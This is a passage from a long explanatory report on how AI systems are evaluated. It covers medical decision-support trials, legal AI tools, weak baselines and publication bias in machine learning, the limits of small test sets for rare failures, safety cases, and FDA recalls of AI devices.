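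Physicians who graded the visits found 13% fewer treatment errors with the AI tool, while GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer. Many researchers use language models as graders because physicians are expensive, and this result suggests that such graders may exaggerate the benefits of an AI tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

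*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later randomized trial of the same tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinicians to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Reviewers again preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool. The odds that a note recorded an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher in that group.

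The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group. The adjustment matters because the trial randomized clinicians instead of patients, and the two groups ended up with a different mix of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients than others, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics.

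Even the adjusted result has a 95% confidence interval that runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, so the tool may have prevented some failures or none. With only 196 failures in total, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Two weeks is also too short to see the effect of treating high blood pressure properly, although the AI group was no better at diagnosing or treating it. Penda's clinicians had also had access to the earlier version of AI Consult since February 2024, so some in the control group may already have learned from it.

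The tool seems to have been safe, as independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospitalizations to it. It cost about four cents per patient. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) about a child who would have gone home with a missed diagnosis if AI Consult hadn't flagged the case. There may be many such children, but too few to show up clearly in the trial's main result.

### When better notes don't mean better care

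The Kenyan studies judged most of the clinicians' decisions from written notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Kano, Nigeria, was designed to test whether written notes are good enough for this. Community health workers at two clinics examined patients and wrote care plans, which they could revise after receiving feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patients independently, provided the actual treatment, and later rated both versions of each plan without knowing which was which.

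The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the plans preferred the revised versions, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement.

| Study | Judged from notes | Judged from patients |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 13% fewer treatment errors | No clear difference in how patients felt |
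| Agweyu and colleagues | 71% higher odds of an appropriate treatment plan | No clear difference in treatment failure |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Reviewers preferred the AI-assisted plans | Physicians who examined the patients saw little or no improvement |

A language model is very good at making a plan look complete, which may be part of what the reviewers were rewarding. It can't tell from a note that the health worker forgot to ask about a fever. To check whether such omissions explained the poor result, Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded. The model's feedback improved, but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

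The physicians could be wrong too, so the researchers also used laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infections and anemia. The model's feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, which saves money. It also led them to order tests for urinary tract infections and anemia that were negative, and it didn't significantly increase the number of cases they would have found.

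The Nigerian study used a prototype in early 2025, and its patients were often too ill for a health worker to treat alone. The workers said they would normally have referred 77% of them to a physician. The study's results may therefore underestimate what a language model can do for simpler complaints. These limitations don't explain the difference between the two kinds of reviewer as easily, because both judged plans for the same patients.

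Human oversight didn't filter out much of the bad advice. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that moved their plan closer to the physician's. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), another study in African primary care, also found that clinicians took up harmful and beneficial advice unevenly. In 118 visits (8%), the tool led to changes that completely removed a risk in the clinician's original notes.

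### The bar exam as a measure of legal ability

The best-known exam claim in law dates from March 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Eric Martínez re-examined it in a 2024 paper, *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems with how the essays were graded, which cast doubt on the reported essay score. He also compared GPT-4's reported scores with those of different groups of people.

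| Compared with | Percentile overall | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| People who took the exam in February | about 90th | not estimated |
| People who took it in July | below 69th | about 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Many people who take the bar exam in February failed it in July, so they are an easy group to beat. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 was about average overall and weak on the essays. The essays are the part of the exam that most resembles legal work, since they require applying the law to a set of facts in writing.

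Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, and a current one would probably do far better on the essays. But the objection that Kapoor and colleagues raise would apply even to a perfect score, because clients don't hire lawyers to answer exam questions. They point out that the most valuable tasks, such as preparing a court filing, are also among the hardest to test. Two good lawyers might choose different arguments, so there is no single correct answer to grade against.

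Exam results also depend on how researchers write their prompts. Changing only the order of the examples in a prompt can shift a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more. A law firm that trains its staff to write good prompts might therefore get better results than those published, while a tenant with no legal training might get worse ones.

### Research tools and the lawyers who use them

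Legal publishers sell language models that search a database of cases and laws before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This should reduce hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 Stanford-led study by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, tested several of these products on more than 200 legal questions. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on about 43%.

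The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Most of these errors may be harder to catch than the invented cases that have embarrassed lawyers in court, because the cited case exists and a lawyer has to read it to find the problem. The 17% may not match the error rate in an ordinary law office, because some of the questions were deliberately tricky, such as those that assumed something false about the law. The companies have also had more than two years to improve their products.

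A firm still can't predict the quality of its lawyers' work from the tool's error rate, since lawyers can correct some mistakes and overlook others. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz tested this with a randomized trial in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2023. Sixty law students completed four legal tasks, some of them with help from GPT-4. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work improved only slightly, and not on every task.

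*AI-Powered Lawyering*, a later trial released in 2025 by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, found clearer gains. It compared law students' work on six tasks done with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, and with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval. Both tools significantly improved quality overall. Productivity rose on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. The gains were especially large on complex work such as drafting a persuasive letter.

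These trials measure legal work better than the bar exam does because the students produced the kinds of documents that junior lawyers write. Grading the document is also fairer in law than in medicine, since a letter or memo is often what the client is paying for, while a medical note only records the care. The trials still left out clients who withhold facts and opponents who look for mistakes. Experienced lawyers might also gain less than students, or notice errors more quickly.

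### Whether stronger models are enough

AI developers can reply that all these gaps will close as models improve. The legal trials give this some support, since o1-preview improved the students' work more than GPT-4 had. But o1-preview also introduced some hallucinations, while students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as those with no AI. Vincent AI's search of real legal sources may therefore have mattered as much as the strength of the model.

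A test from October 2026 also suggests that software design matters. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment in the Google Health app, offered to 5,960 US adults who wanted to prepare for a medical appointment. One group got a chatbot with minimal instructions, and the others got one of two agents that led them through the preparation step by step.

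Clinicians rated the medical safety of all the conversations about equally high, but they found those with the structured agents more complete and better suited to the patient. People who used these agents were also more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. These results are encouraging because incomplete conversations were a large part of the problem in the study by Bean and colleagues. However, participants answered the survey immediately after the chat, so nobody knows yet whether their appointments went better.

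In Kenya, the quality of the advice doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red-alert responses and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of them. The panel considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. A stronger model could have improved little on the 92%, unless the panel, which also worked from written records, was too generous. In Nigeria, by contrast, the model's recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan further from the physician's as closer to it, so better advice might have helped a lot.

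The clearest way to settle the question would be to give one group of users an old model and a similar group in the same clinic a new one, then compare what happens to their patients. Microsoft plans a narrower study next, in which patients at Beth Israel Deaconess will talk to MAI-DxO directly and physicians will evaluate them independently. That study will use real patients instead of simulated ones, but finding out whether doctors make better decisions with the system would take another trial.

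## Weak comparisons, unpublished results and the incentives behind them

A comparison between a new AI system and an existing method, called the baseline, is informative only if the researchers choose a good baseline and run it properly. A baseline is weak if it performs worse than what people in the field could easily use instead. For example, a hospital that already predicts falls with a simple formula learns little from a paper in which a neural network beats guessing.

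Researchers can choose a weak baseline without meaning to. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019) describes teams that search for the best settings for their own model but leave rival models on default settings. Other teams don't compare their model with a simple method at all. If a simple method is right 95% of the time and a large neural network 97%, a paper that reports only the 97% makes the network look far more valuable than it is.

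### Simulating air and water

Some of the best evidence on weak baselines comes from engineering simulation. Engineers predict how air flows over a wing or water through a pipe by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as speed and pressure vary over time and space. Standard software divides the space into a grid and calculates the flow in small steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. A neural network trained on many solved examples can give an approximate answer much faster, which would help a designer testing thousands of wing shapes.

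Two Princeton physicists, McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked whether the comparisons behind these speed claims were fair. They searched the publications of researchers in the field, as well as papers that cited two influential articles. They found 82 papers, available by April 2023, that used machine learning to solve an equation related to fluids and compared its speed or cost with a standard method. In 76 of these, the researchers claimed that machine learning did better, and in 4 that it did worse. A comparison had to meet two conditions to count as fair:

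- The two methods are equally accurate or take equally long.
- The standard method is an efficient one for that equation.

Papers often break the first condition because researchers create training data by solving examples on a fine grid. They then time the network against that same slow calculation, even though the network's answers are less accurate. An engineer who could accept less accuracy would use a coarser grid. Going from 64 by 64 cells to 8 by 8 leaves one cell in 64 and often allows time steps eight times as long, so the same program could run about 500 times faster. McGreivy and Hakim point out that this kind of comparison could make a method run on a coarser grid appear orders of magnitude faster than itself.

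Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one condition, 14 met both and 2 were doubtful. The papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements. McGreivy and Hakim also used stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons from ten papers, and the standard method beat machine learning in seven. The table shows five of the ten.

| Problem | Original claim for machine learning | Against a stronger baseline |
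|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow, first paper | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow, second paper | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Advection, in which a flow carries something along | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, often used to calculate pressure | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

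The ten papers weren't a random sample. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited work on simple problems, where standard methods may be especially hard to beat. Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells AI simulations, responded that AI might do better on complex industrial problems. But a Google Research team had independently reached conclusions similar to the audit's, and the team's leader moved on to weather and climate, where AI seemed more promising. The 79% figure also depends on the judgment of two people, although when they were unsure whether a paper met a condition, they counted it as met.

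The same field publishes very few failures. In a random sample of papers, McGreivy and Hakim found 232 whose abstracts described experimental results as good or bad. Of these, 220 (94.8%) mentioned only good results, 12 mentioned both and none mentioned only bad ones.

This could mean that machine learning nearly always works, so they also looked at 60 papers that used physics-informed neural networks, a popular method that specialists know is slower than standard software for this kind of problem. Only 7 of the 60 compared the method's speed with that of standard software anywhere, and 5 did so in the abstract. Of the 76 papers in the first group that claimed an advantage, 61 put it in the abstract. Researchers in this field evidently tend to report speed when it makes their method look good.

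### Speed-ups after the cost of training

Even a fair comparison of running times usually leaves out the cost of creating the training examples and training the network. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, calculate how many solutions an engineer needs before a network saves any time or money:

break-even number = (cost of training data + cost of training) / (cost of one standard solution − cost of one network solution)

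They applied this to the paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator, a widely used type of network. In the paper's main application, the network produced each solution 440 times faster than the standard method. But preparing the network took about as long as producing 20,000 solutions with the standard method, and the application needed only 30,000. The network was therefore about 1.5 times faster for the whole job, including preparation.

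Huang and colleagues also timed such a network on a common test problem, flow through a porous material. On a 64-by-64 grid, with 1,000 training examples, the network took 0.68 milliseconds per solution, while an equally accurate standard method took 8.9 milliseconds. The network had to produce about 31,000 solutions before the time it saved made up for the time spent training it. On a 512-by-512 grid, it had to produce about 920,000, because the finer grid made the network slower and its training longer but hardly improved its accuracy, which the standard method could still match on a coarse grid.

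A company that simulates millions of similar parts could therefore save a lot with a network, while one that needs only a few hundred simulations would lose by using one. These numbers cover only one equation and one type of network, which the researchers did not tune. Most of their other choices favored the network, which ran on a graphics card while the standard method used a single processor core.

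An easy test problem can exaggerate a method's value, much as a weak baseline can. Biferale and Buzzicotti (2026) note in *Generative AI in Turbulence* that AI researchers often test their methods on a smooth two-dimensional flow. This flow lacks the violent small-scale fluctuations of three-dimensional turbulence, so a network that simulates it well may still miss the extreme gusts that an engineer most needs to know about.

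### Leads of one percentage point in medical imaging

In medical imaging, many claimed improvements are too small for the available test data to confirm. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference. Some were about classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease, and the rest about segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumor. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat existing ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference could be due to chance.

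The typical lead in classification was one percentage point, and the median test set had 500 images, so the winning method got about five more images right than the runner-up. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated, for each paper, the probability that the new method was no better than the runner-up. That probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58% of them. Among the segmentation papers, it was above 5% in 53% and above 30% in 25%.

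A claim with a 10% chance of being wrong falls short of the usual scientific standard but is still probably right, so these results do not mean that 86% of the claims are false. The researchers had to estimate from other data how often two models get the same images right, but their conclusions held for a range of estimates. Confirming a one-point lead would take a test set of about 4,000 images, which doctors would usually have to label.

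### Medicine's file drawer

Publication bias is the tendency for favorable results to be published more often than unfavorable ones. It is hard to measure because unpublished studies usually leave no public record. Medicine is a partial exception because researchers list many studies in a public registry, so others can check later whether the results were published.

Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025), in *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care*, searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, and found 316 AI studies completed before 2021. They then looked for results published in the registry or a journal within three years of completion.

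| Type of study | Completed | Disclosed results within three years |
|---|---|---|
| All AI studies | 316 | 20.6% |
| Trials, in which researchers assign a treatment or tool | 136 | 30.1% |
| Randomized trials | 74 | 36.5% |

Earlier studies of medical trials in general mostly found higher disclosure rates, often over shorter periods. Teams disclosed results within two years for 61% of cancer trials and 36% of trials at US academic medical centers, and within 30 months for 46% of trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. At a Spanish hospital, the rate was 31% after three years, about the same as for AI trials.

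The AI rate may look worse than it is. Laws or funders may have required many of the other trials to report, while few AI studies faced such rules. Maru and colleagues also matched papers to studies by registration number, so they would have missed any paper whose abstract omitted it. Preprints don't explain the gap, because a search of six preprint servers found only eight more studies with results. The share of studies with results published in a journal within three years rose from 9% for those completed in 2018 to 22% for those completed in 2020.

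Unpublished results aren't necessarily bad ones. *Publication and related biases in health services research* (Ayorinde, Williams and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey that asked researchers why they hadn't published their evaluations of health care software. Their reasons included a lack of time, legal or political obstacles, weak study quality and a belief that nobody else would be interested. Fewer than one in five of the people contacted replied, so the survey identifies possible reasons but not how common each one is.

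The same review covers 62 completed trials of electronic health records, 15 of them unpublished. Investigators shared the results of seven of the unpublished trials, three of which were positive. Of the trials with positive results, 92% were published, compared with 75% of those with neutral or negative results. This difference is consistent with publication bias, but with so few trials it could easily be due to chance.

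Even so, the missing studies make published success rates hard to interpret. For example, Han and colleagues found that 70 of 86 randomized AI trials had positive results. If those 86 were also only 36.5% of completed trials, the total would be about 236, and the true success rate could be from 30%, if every missing trial failed, to 93%, if every one succeeded.

### How selection inflates accuracy

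Selective publication can raise the average reported accuracy even if every team does its work honestly. Suppose many teams test models that are all truly 70% accurate. Each team uses 100 test cases, and only results above 75% reach print. Some teams will get an easier set of cases than others. The standard deviation of their results is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

The 75% cutoff is 1.09 standard deviations above the true accuracy of 70%. On a normal (bell-shaped) curve, about 14% of results are above the cutoff, and they average about 77%. An exact calculation using whole numbers of cases gives 11% and 78%. A reader who averages the published results would therefore overestimate the models' accuracy by seven or eight points, even though no paper contains an error.

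The number of test cases matters a great deal. The next table repeats the normal-curve calculation for other sizes.

| Test cases per study | Share of studies published | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 79% |
| 100 | 14% | 77% |
| 400 | 1.5% | 76% |

Published accuracy falls as studies get larger, even though the models are equally good. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) shows the same pattern in real research. Papers on detecting Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia from brain scans tend to report lower accuracy when they have more data, although more data should make a model better or leave it unchanged.

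Saidi and colleagues suspect two causes. One is publication bias, and the other is overfitting to the test set, which happens when a team keeps adjusting a model until it suits the particular cases in the test. They describe a team's result with n cases as

observed accuracy = A + αnᵝ + w

Here A is the accuracy that models in the field would reach with unlimited data. Because α and β are negative, the sum of the first two terms rises toward A as n grows. The last term, w, is a random error that varies less in larger studies. Its average is ζ/√n, where ζ measures overfitting, so overfitting adds most to the scores of small studies. The researchers represent publication bias separately, as a cutoff below which results are never published. They then estimate the curve from the published results, using a statistical method designed for data missing below such a cutoff.

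The method recovered the true curve in simulations. For real brain scans, Saidi and colleagues compared their estimates of A with the results of large studies that weren't in their data.

| Condition | Estimated limit (95% confidence interval) | Large study | Its sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

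Two of the large studies fall within the estimated range, but the autism result is well below it, so the corrected estimates may still be too high. The method also assumes that a single curve can describe the average performance of every model in a field. Small studies may also differ from large ones for other reasons, such as using data from one hospital and including only patients with a clear diagnosis. The model is therefore stronger evidence that published averages are too high than it is for any specific corrected figure.

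### What researchers gain from good results

Machine learning journals and conferences favor new methods that beat old ones, so a weak baseline can improve a paper's chances of acceptance. Researchers can also choose their benchmark, or standard set of test problems. Huang and colleagues compared published results for the Fourier neural operator and another network, U-Net. The Fourier neural operator beat U-Net on every task in one benchmark, 43% of tasks in another and 20% in a third. A team that accurately reported its results on only one of these benchmarks could still mislead readers about which network is generally better.

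Personal rewards can matter too. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy recalls switching to machine learning in 2018 mainly for the higher salaries, better job prospects and prestige. McGreivy then tried a physics-informed neural network on a very simple equation that wasn't in the paper introducing the method. Getting a reasonable answer took a lot of tuning, and the method never worked on slightly harder equations. A friend at another university had also failed to get good results.

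McGreivy reported these failures only in a poster at an obscure conference. It took four years for anyone to publish a paper on how the method fails, while the original paper had 14,000 citations by 2025. This is one person's account, but it fits the audit's finding that papers on this method rarely mention its speed.

Field tests are much slower and more expensive than tests on old records, which also pushes researchers toward weaker evidence. A researcher who needs several papers to get a job has good reason to keep using old records. Enlarging the test set is also unappealing, because it may only erase a small lead over other methods.

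Companies often control the software and data that an independent test would need. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, was already in hundreds of hospitals when the critical Michigan study appeared. But companies don't seem to publish much less than other organizations. In Maru and colleagues' full set of AI studies, journals published results within three years for 14% of studies sponsored by industry, 12% by hospitals and 15% by universities. These rates are somewhat too low because they include recent studies that had not yet had three years to publish, but their similarity gives little sign that companies are the main cause of the problem.

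### Upbeat wording

Spin is reporting that gives readers a misleading impression without an outright lie. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) looked for spin in 62 papers from 2019 that used machine learning to predict outcomes such as cancer survival, and judged that 35 of them (56%) used overly strong words. The reviewers searched for terms such as "excellent" and "perfect", then read each one in context to decide whether the results justified it.

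The reviewers also found that none of the 62 papers referred to a study protocol, so nobody could check whether the researchers had changed their plans after seeing the results. In 15 papers (24%), the results didn't match the methods section. One team planned five models and reported only two. Of the 36 papers that developed several models, 32 compared them in the discussion, but none had calculated how many patients they would need to detect a difference.

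Machine learning papers may contain no more spin than others. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* found possible or probable spin in 44.6% of 663 abstracts on psychiatric treatments. That rate isn't directly comparable with the one from Dhiman and colleagues, who read whole papers and so had more text in which to find an exaggeration. Both rates also depend on judgment, by people in Dhiman's study and by a language model in the psychiatric one.

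### Accepting papers before the results are known

Registered reports are one way to reduce publication bias. Reviewers judge the question and the method before the researchers run the experiment, and if the journal accepts the paper, it promises to publish the results whatever they are, as long as the researchers follow their plan. Weak baselines are also easier to fix at this stage, because reviewers can ask for better ones before anyone knows which method will perform best.

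*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported a positive result, but only 44% of 71 registered reports did. The gap suggests that many failures had been going unpublished. Psychologists might use registered reports for ideas they already doubt, which could explain some of the difference but is unlikely to explain all 52 points.

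McGreivy and Hakim want machine learning journals and conferences to accept registered reports too. The format may not suit the early development of a model, when researchers change their plans every day. It would better suit the final test of a finished system, such as a silent trial in a hospital, where the team can specify the model, the patients and the measure of success in advance. McGreivy and Hakim also suggest that funders pay experts to set challenge problems with an agreed way to check the answers, which would leave researchers less freedom to choose a flattering comparison.

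Lee argues for publishing more failures of all kinds, since language models can now search through far more of them than a person could read. In one chemistry project, adding failed reactions to a model's training data improved its predictions. But Lee hasn't tested the broader proposal and acknowledges several obstacles. Other researchers may learn nothing from a failure caused by a programming mistake, competitors can benefit from an honest report, and hiring committees would have to start giving credit for such work. Many researchers also give up before submitting to a journal. Lee cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results.

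Medical researchers can disclose a failure without writing a paper by posting a short summary of results on ClinicalTrials.gov. For AI studies completed before 2021, only 7% of teams had posted a summary within three years.

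## Rare failures that test sets cannot show

Even if researchers published every result, some dangerous failures would be too rare to appear in their studies. Accuracy scores also don't separate dangerous errors from minor ones. Suppose two papers each report a system that checks 10,000 brain scans for bleeding with 99% accuracy. One system makes 100 false alarms, which take a radiologist a few minutes each. The other makes 90 false alarms and misses 10 bleeds, and some of those patients may die.

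Average accuracy counts every error equally, so it is a poor guide when one kind of error is much worse than the rest. A hospital needs to know how often the system makes the worst kind of error. If that error occurs once in 100,000 scans, a test on 10,000 scans has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it.

### How much a clean test proves

A simple formula called the rule of three shows how high a system's failure rate could still be after a test with no failures. Suppose the system fails with probability p in each case, independently of the other cases. The chance that it gets through n cases without failing is

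(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one failure.

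| Cases with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | One in a million |
| 3 billion | One in a billion |

A hospital that used a system on 50,000 patients a year, after testing it on 1,000 cases without a failure, could still see 150 failures a year. The last row shows the error rate that George Pappas said designers of safety-critical systems want. A single failure in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so developers would need 4.7 million cases instead of three million to show a rate below one in a million.

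In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, reviewers attributed no deaths or hospitalizations to the tool. If about half of the 9,691 patients were in the AI group, the tool could still cause one death or hospitalization for every 1,600 patients.

Only cases in which the failure could have happened count toward n. If 70 of 1,000 test patients are ill and the system catches them all, it could still miss about 4% of ill patients. If only five of the 70 are children, it could miss up to 45% of ill children. (The exact formula gives this figure, because 3/n is too rough for such small numbers.)

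The rule also assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble future ones. A thousand scans from 100 patients provide less evidence than a thousand scans from different patients. A major software update can also introduce failures, so a clean record for the old version may be weak evidence about the new one.

### How far a driverless car must drive

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock at RAND, a US research organization, used this reasoning in *Driving to Safety* to work out how much test driving would show that driverless cars are safe. They started from the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars would have to drive day and night at 25 miles per hour for 12.5 years without killing anyone. Google's test cars had covered only about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

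The same calculation is much easier for less serious events, because they happen more often.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

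The second row is more realistic because it allows for some failures. It uses the formula

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

where H is the human failure rate per mile and λ is the lower rate that the cars really achieve. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number of miles rises steeply as the two rates get closer. Showing that driverless cars cause 5% fewer deaths would take 215 billion miles.

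Even these numbers are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the death and injury rates for human drivers are known and fixed. The US death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and the injury rate is uncertain because many injuries go unreported.

The basic problem was already known. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complained that a version of the RAND study ignored two aerospace papers written almost 25 years earlier. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion still holds for deaths. A developer can't prove a very low death rate by test driving alone before the cars go on sale. They recommended adding simulations, tests of specific dangerous situations and limited pilot programs.

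### What a failure analysis contains

When a test is too small to measure the worst failures, researchers can still learn a lot from the errors they do find. A good failure analysis covers six things, shown here for the system that checks brain scans.

| Part | What the researchers would report |
|---|---|
| Types of error | Missed bleeds, false alarms and bleeds marked in the wrong place |
| Severity | How many of the missed bleeds needed urgent surgery |
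| Subgroups | Error rates for children, older patients and people with earlier brain injuries |
| Conditions | Whether errors cluster on blurred scans or on one type of scanner |
| Detectability | How often a radiologist notices the error in time |
| Recovery | Whether doctors can still treat the patient after the delay |

Whether a system's errors have something in common can change a hospital's decision, even when the accuracy stays the same. If all ten bleeds the system missed came from one type of scanner, the hospital could use it safely on its other scanners, or at least have a good reason to test that. If the misses had nothing in common, staff would have no simple way to avoid them.

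Many papers omit some or all of the analysis of performance errors. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (2026) checked reports of medical trials against CONSORT-AI, a reporting checklist for AI trials. Only 36.5% of the reports fully covered this analysis, although 98.6% stated what the AI was for. None described how the researchers handled poor-quality input data, such as an unreadable image.

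*Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (2025) examined 19 published trials and 21 trial protocols and also found that they consistently lacked information about errors. The omission is especially worrying in the protocols, because a team that doesn't plan to record errors may be unable to reconstruct them afterward. Some teams may have analyzed errors without publishing the results, but when a paper mentions no serious errors, readers can't tell whether the researchers looked for them.

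Both audits cover randomized trials or plans for them, so they don't show how often the far more numerous retrospective studies include a failure analysis.

### Safety cases in aviation and rail

Rail companies and parts of the aviation industry often have to present a safety case before they put a new system into service. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Engineers writing a safety case start with the accidents that could happen and explain what would prevent each one, whereas a typical machine learning paper starts with a dataset and reports how often the model was right.

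Suppose a railway wants to use a camera system to spot people on the track. The engineers would list what could make it miss someone, such as fog, low sun or a dirty lens. For each hazard, they would provide test results or describe a backup, such as radar or a rule that slows the train when the image is poor. They would also say who monitors the system and when to switch it off.

Backups can greatly reduce the testing needed. About 3,000 clean tests of the camera and 3,000 of the radar would show that each misses fewer than one person in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both would miss the same person less than once in a million. Showing this directly would take three million clean tests. But if heavy fog blinds both in one encounter out of 10,000, the true failure rate is at least 100 times what the engineers calculated. Much of the work in a safety case is therefore looking for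 causes that could make several protections fail at once.

A fatal crash described by the National Academies committee shows why accuracy on separate images isn't enough. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The vision system kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, which delayed the braking. An ordinary accuracy test would have counted some wrong labels but not measured the delay. Engineers preparing a safety case would have had to say what the car does while its classification keeps changing.

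The committee notes that people get worse at monitoring robots as the tasks become more complex and as each person has more robots to watch. A developer who relies on a human backup should therefore test whether that person notices failures under normal working conditions. Mathematical limits on what a machine may do can provide another backup, but most problems in robotics are too complex for current methods.

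Safety cases cover only the hazards that somebody thought of, and the company seeking approval usually writes them. An independent assessor can challenge the argument but still needs good test data to judge it. For AI systems, a safety case is best seen as a way to decide which tests matter most.

### Recalls of medical devices

Once a system is on sale, official records can reveal failures that no study was large enough to find. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes recalls of medical devices, which may involve repairing a device or correcting its software instead of removing it from the market.

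*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) searched recall records for 950 AI devices in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) a total of 182 times, and 109 of those recalls concerned errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the same process, 510(k). That process doesn't require companies to test a device on people first.

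The odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This suggests that better testing before sale might have caught some of the problems. But a spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found a similar pattern in the raw figures. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43.

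| Clinical performance study | Devices | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

The gap shrank when Ren and colleagues accounted for other differences between the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it didn't. The uncertainty around each figure is much larger than the difference between them. Whether a device included hardware mattered more. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software.

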